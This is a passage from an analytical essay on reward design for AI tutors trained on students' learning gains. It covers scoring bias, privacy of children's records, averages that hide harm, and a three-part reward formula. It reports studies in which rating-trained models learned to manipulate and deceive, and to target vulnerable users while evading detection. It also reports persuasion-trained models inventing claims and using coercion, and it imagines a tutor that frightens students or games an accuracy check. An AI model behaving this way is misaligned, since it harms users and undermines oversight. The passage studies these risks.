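The scoring formula can favour some students over others. Under the gain formula that Macina and colleagues used with simulated students, a student who goes from 80% to 90% scores 0.5, while one who goes from 20% to 30% scores 0.125. Both gained ten points, but the stronger student's gain counts four times as much. Plain points would treat them equally but still favour fast learners, who gain more points from the same number of comments. GRPO removes much of this bias when it compares comments on the same student's work, because it adjusts for how widely the scores in each group vary, but the bias remains in a class average.

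Writing and judgement are harder to score than maths problems. Adak and colleagues note that research on AI tutors is concentrated in subjects such as maths and programming, where correctness is easier to measure, and that its conclusions may not hold for creative or open-ended work. If most of the reward comes from maths problems, a model may learn to find one mistake and ask a question with one right answer. That kind of feedback would do little for an essay that has no mistakes but is dull.

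A developer could have people mark each student's next essay without knowing which comment the student had read. But markers disagree, which makes the trial more expensive. If only half of the variation in marks reflects real differences in quality, a true effect of 0.15 standard deviations would be measured as about 0.11, and the trial would need about 1,400 students per group instead of 700. Improvement in judgement is even harder to measure, because a better sense of which arguments are worth making may take years to show. For feedback meant to improve judgement, a developer may do better to keep using experts' rubrics and readers' opinions, despite their weaknesses.

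### Rewarding a model for changing people

Most training methods treat people's preferences as fixed. Carroll and colleagues study what happens when an AI system can change them. In their mathematical model, a person's state includes beliefs, preferences and emotions, and the score an action gets can depend on that state. The system's actions can change the state, and therefore the scores it gets later.

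In one example, Bob doesn't want to see conspiracy theories. He scores the first one he sees −100, but it turns him into a believer, and he scores each later one +100. After three rounds the total is +100 and rising. A system that maximises the scores Bob gives in each round will therefore convert him if it looks at least three rounds ahead.

Ratings already give a model an incentive to influence people. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams and Carroll, 2024) reports that models trained on ratings from simulated users learned to manipulate and deceive. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the models learned to identify and target them while behaving well with everyone else, which made the problem harder to detect.

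Rewarding a tutor for what students learn makes influence its whole aim, since a tutor that changes nothing about its students gets no reward. Banning influence would mean banning teaching, and Carroll and colleagues name educational assistants as a case where influence may be the main benefit. The problem is separating wanted changes from unwanted ones. A tutor could raise maths scores by frightening students into extra practice, persuading them to neglect history, or discouraging the weakest from taking the test. Marking absent students' answers as wrong would deal with the last of these, but the other two would still look like good teaching.

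*Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (Wei, Desai and colleagues, 2026) shows that a model rewarded almost entirely for changing someone's mind can become more persuasive and also invent more claims. The researchers trained small language models to play the prosecutor in historical criminal trials, with another model as the juror. The reward was the rise in the juror's belief that the defendant should be convicted, plus a small term for correct formatting. When the juror's belief began at 10%, one model raised it by an average of 0.49 before training and 0.86 after. Invented claims rose from about one per trial to more than six. Some of these were probably not deliberate, because the models often failed to identify their own inventions as false when asked.

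A prosecutor can win with a false claim, but the test gives a tutor a reason to be accurate, because a student who believes something false about percentages will usually get the coat question wrong. The test doesn't discourage the tutor from using pressure or fear, which can make people work harder. Wei and colleagues also found that the trained prosecutors used more coercive language.

Carroll and colleagues show that changing how far ahead the model looks does not reliably solve the problem. A tutor rewarded for tomorrow's quiz has little time to reshape a student's attitudes, but its reward is unaffected if the student is exhausted next month. Rewarding it for next year's exam would give it a reason to avoid exhausting the student, but also a year in which it could make the student anxious or dependent.

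Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible objectives and find that each one either permits unwanted influence or is too cautious to be much use. The most cautious allows a policy only if the person, in every state they might end up in, would rate it at least as highly as doing nothing. The pointer might pass if "nothing" means no reply, because the student would probably prefer some help to none, both when tired tonight and when taking the test next week. It fails if the comparison is with the full solution the student asked for, because tonight the student would rather have the answer, £28.80. The developer has to choose the comparison because the mathematics doesn't determine it.

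Kanwal and Tran argue that developers can't avoid changing people's preferences through AI, so they should govern how it happens. They want changes that people endorse on reflection, with accurate beliefs and protection against manipulation. Learning percentages would usually meet this standard. But Bob also endorses his new beliefs once he has them, so approval after the change proves little. It is better to ask people beforehand whether they want to change, as a study mode does, and to ask again later. Nobody has yet shown that a developer can train a tutor to follow Kanwal and Tran's framework.

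### Records of children's learning

Rewarding AI feedback for what people learn requires a record that links the comment each person read to how that person did later, whereas a rating can be anonymous. Many of those people are children. Google made its Gemini chatbot available to school students of all ages in August 2026, as Jiang (2026) reports in *Schools Caught Flat-Footed After Google Makes Gemini Chatbot Available to All Students*. A record of a child's mistakes over a year could reveal a learning disability or trouble at home. US law generally requires a parent's consent before an online service collects personal data from a child under 13.

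A trial can often be run with much less data than a company might like to keep. Suppose a school randomly shows each student one of two comments on the shirt question. For each comment, the school could send the developer three numbers: how many students read it, the total of their later marks and the total of their squared marks. The developer could use these to calculate the difference in average marks and its margin of error. Adjusting for a pre-test takes three more totals. The school could then delete its record of which comment each student read.

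This works for a comment that many students read, but not for one that a model writes about a single essay. Training on that comment's result requires keeping the essay, the comment and the student's next piece of work linked. Longer studies also need longer records. *Who's in Charge?* recommends analysing several of a user's conversations together to find effects that build up over time, which is impossible once the links are deleted.

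### Averages that hide harm

Suppose a kind of comment raises the scores of 80% of students by 0.10 standard deviations and lowers the scores of the other 20% by 0.15. The average effect is 0.8 × 0.10 − 0.2 × 0.15 = 0.05. Training would make such comments more common, even though they harm one student in five.

Finding the harm takes a large trial. To have an 80% chance of detecting a loss of 0.15, the developer needs about 700 affected students in each group, which means about 3,500 students per group in total. If the comment harms only 2% of students, the share of vulnerable users in the experiment by Williams and Carroll, each group needs about 35,000. The developer also has to know which kinds of student to check, because testing 20 kinds at the usual 5% level would produce one false alarm on average, even if the comment had no effect on anyone.

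Average ratings also hide harm, because a comment that most students enjoy and a few find crushing still gets a good average. Learning scores at least let a developer check whether feedback harms learning in groups chosen in advance, such as beginners or students working in a second language. Walker and colleagues say more research is needed on whom AI tools benefit and under what conditions.

If, as a safeguard, the reward were based on whichever group did worst, chance would often decide which group that was, because small groups have the noisiest averages. Checking groups also requires the school to record who belongs to them, including sensitive facts such as disabilities, so protecting vulnerable students can conflict with protecting their privacy.

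### A reward with three parts

One way to answer several of these objections is to give accuracy, learning and approval different roles. Accuracy is a condition that every comment must meet. Learning is the main term. Approval is a minimum, so a comment loses points if readers dislike it but gains nothing from being more popular than necessary. In symbols,

$$\text{reward} = \begin{cases} -20 & \text{if the comment contains an error} \\ g - 10 \times \max(0,\ 3 - a) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

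Here *g* is the learning gain, which is the percentage of students who solve the coat question a week later minus the percentage among students who got no comment. The average rating, on a scale from 1 to 5, is *a*. The reward falls by 10 points for each point that *a* is below the minimum of 3.

The table applies this to the three original replies and two new ones. The first new reply wrongly agrees with the student: "Yes, £28 is right. Well done!" The second is a rude version of the pointer: "Wrong. Did you even read the question? What was the price just before the second cut?" All the numbers are invented.

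| Reply | Average rating | Learning gain (points) | Combined reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| False agreement | 4.7 | −5 | −20 |
| Praise | 4.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Full solution | 4.2 | 6 | 6 |
| Pointer | 3.6 | 10 | 10 |
| Rude pointer | 2.4 | 11 | 5 |

Ratings alone would favour the false agreement, and learning alone would favour the rude pointer. The combined reward favours the ordinary pointer.

Making approval a minimum also removes a reason to flatter. Suppose an opening compliment raises the pointer's rating from 3.6 to 4.6 but distracts some students, so the gain falls from 10 to 8. If the developer added five times the rating to the gain, the compliment would raise the reward from 28 to 31. Under the combined reward, the compliment would lower the reward from 10 to 8.

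Wei and colleagues define their goal similarly, as the largest change in the juror's belief that still meets a minimum standard of conduct. Combining instructions about acceptable strategies, a few clean examples and penalties for misconduct worked better than any single remedy. Training the model to detect invented claims did not reliably help on its own. These results give some support for using several safeguards together, but the juror was a model and the task did not involve anyone learning.

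The minimum rating gives some weight to students' autonomy. Suppose the minimum is 3, and students who are tired and want the answer rate the pointer 2.2 and the full solution 4.6. At a penalty of 10 per missing rating point, the pointer's reward falls from 10 to 2 while the solution's stays at 6, so the model learns to give these students the solution. If the penalty were less than 5 per point, the pointer would still earn more. The size of the penalty sets how much learning a student may give up to get what they asked for, and experiments can't settle what it should be.

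The design also gives no credit for approval above the minimum. A cold comment with a rating of 3.1 and a gain of 10.5 would beat a kind one with a rating of 4.4 and a gain of 10. Few teachers would prefer the cold comment, and a trial would need a great many students to confirm that the half-point gain was real. The developer could raise the minimum, but the design would then reward flattery again for any comment rated below the new minimum.

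The accuracy condition also doesn't stop a model from gaming the test. A judge might accept "every percentage comes off the latest price" as a reasonable simplification, and people who learned that rule would answer the coat question correctly. The rule's flaw would show up only with a wider range of questions.

Influence is harder to deal with. Suppose the tutor adds, "Most students who make this mistake fail the exam", and this is true. Frightened students practise more, so the gain rises to 12, while the rating falls only to 3.1. The comment is accurate and acceptable to its readers, and it gets the highest reward. A developer who objects to teaching by fear would have to anticipate this and prohibit it separately.

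Finally, the pointer's average gain of 10 points could combine an average gain of 14 for the 80% of students who know how to work out a percentage with an average loss of 6 for the beginners who don't. If the full solution raises everyone's results by 6, the pointer still gets the higher reward, although it leaves beginners 12 points worse off than the solution would. Giving the solution to beginners and the pointer to everyone else would raise the average gain to 12.4, but the tutor would need to collect more data about what each student can already do.
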